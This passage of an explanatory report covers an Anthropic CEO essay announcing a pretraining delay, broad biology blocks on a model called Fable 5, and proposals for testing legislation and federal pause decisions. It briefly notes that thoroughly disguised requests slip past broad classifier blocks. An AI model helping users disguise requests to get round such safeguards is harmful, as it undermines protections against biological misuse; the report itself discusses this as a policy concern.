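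The essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Ending this delay, unlike ending the release pause, did not require better classifiers.

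In June, Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with very broad biology blocks instead of waiting for a more precise classifier. But broad blocking does little to stop thoroughly disguised requests, and each request it misses does more harm when the model is more capable. Anthropic's decision to hold models back suggests that it no longer thought wider blocking was enough, or that it was unwilling to impose it on users.

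The decision was voluntary, unlike the suspension in June. Anthropic had said then that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Amodei now proposed legislation requiring testing and auditing, and Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal standards centre decide when a pause is warranted.
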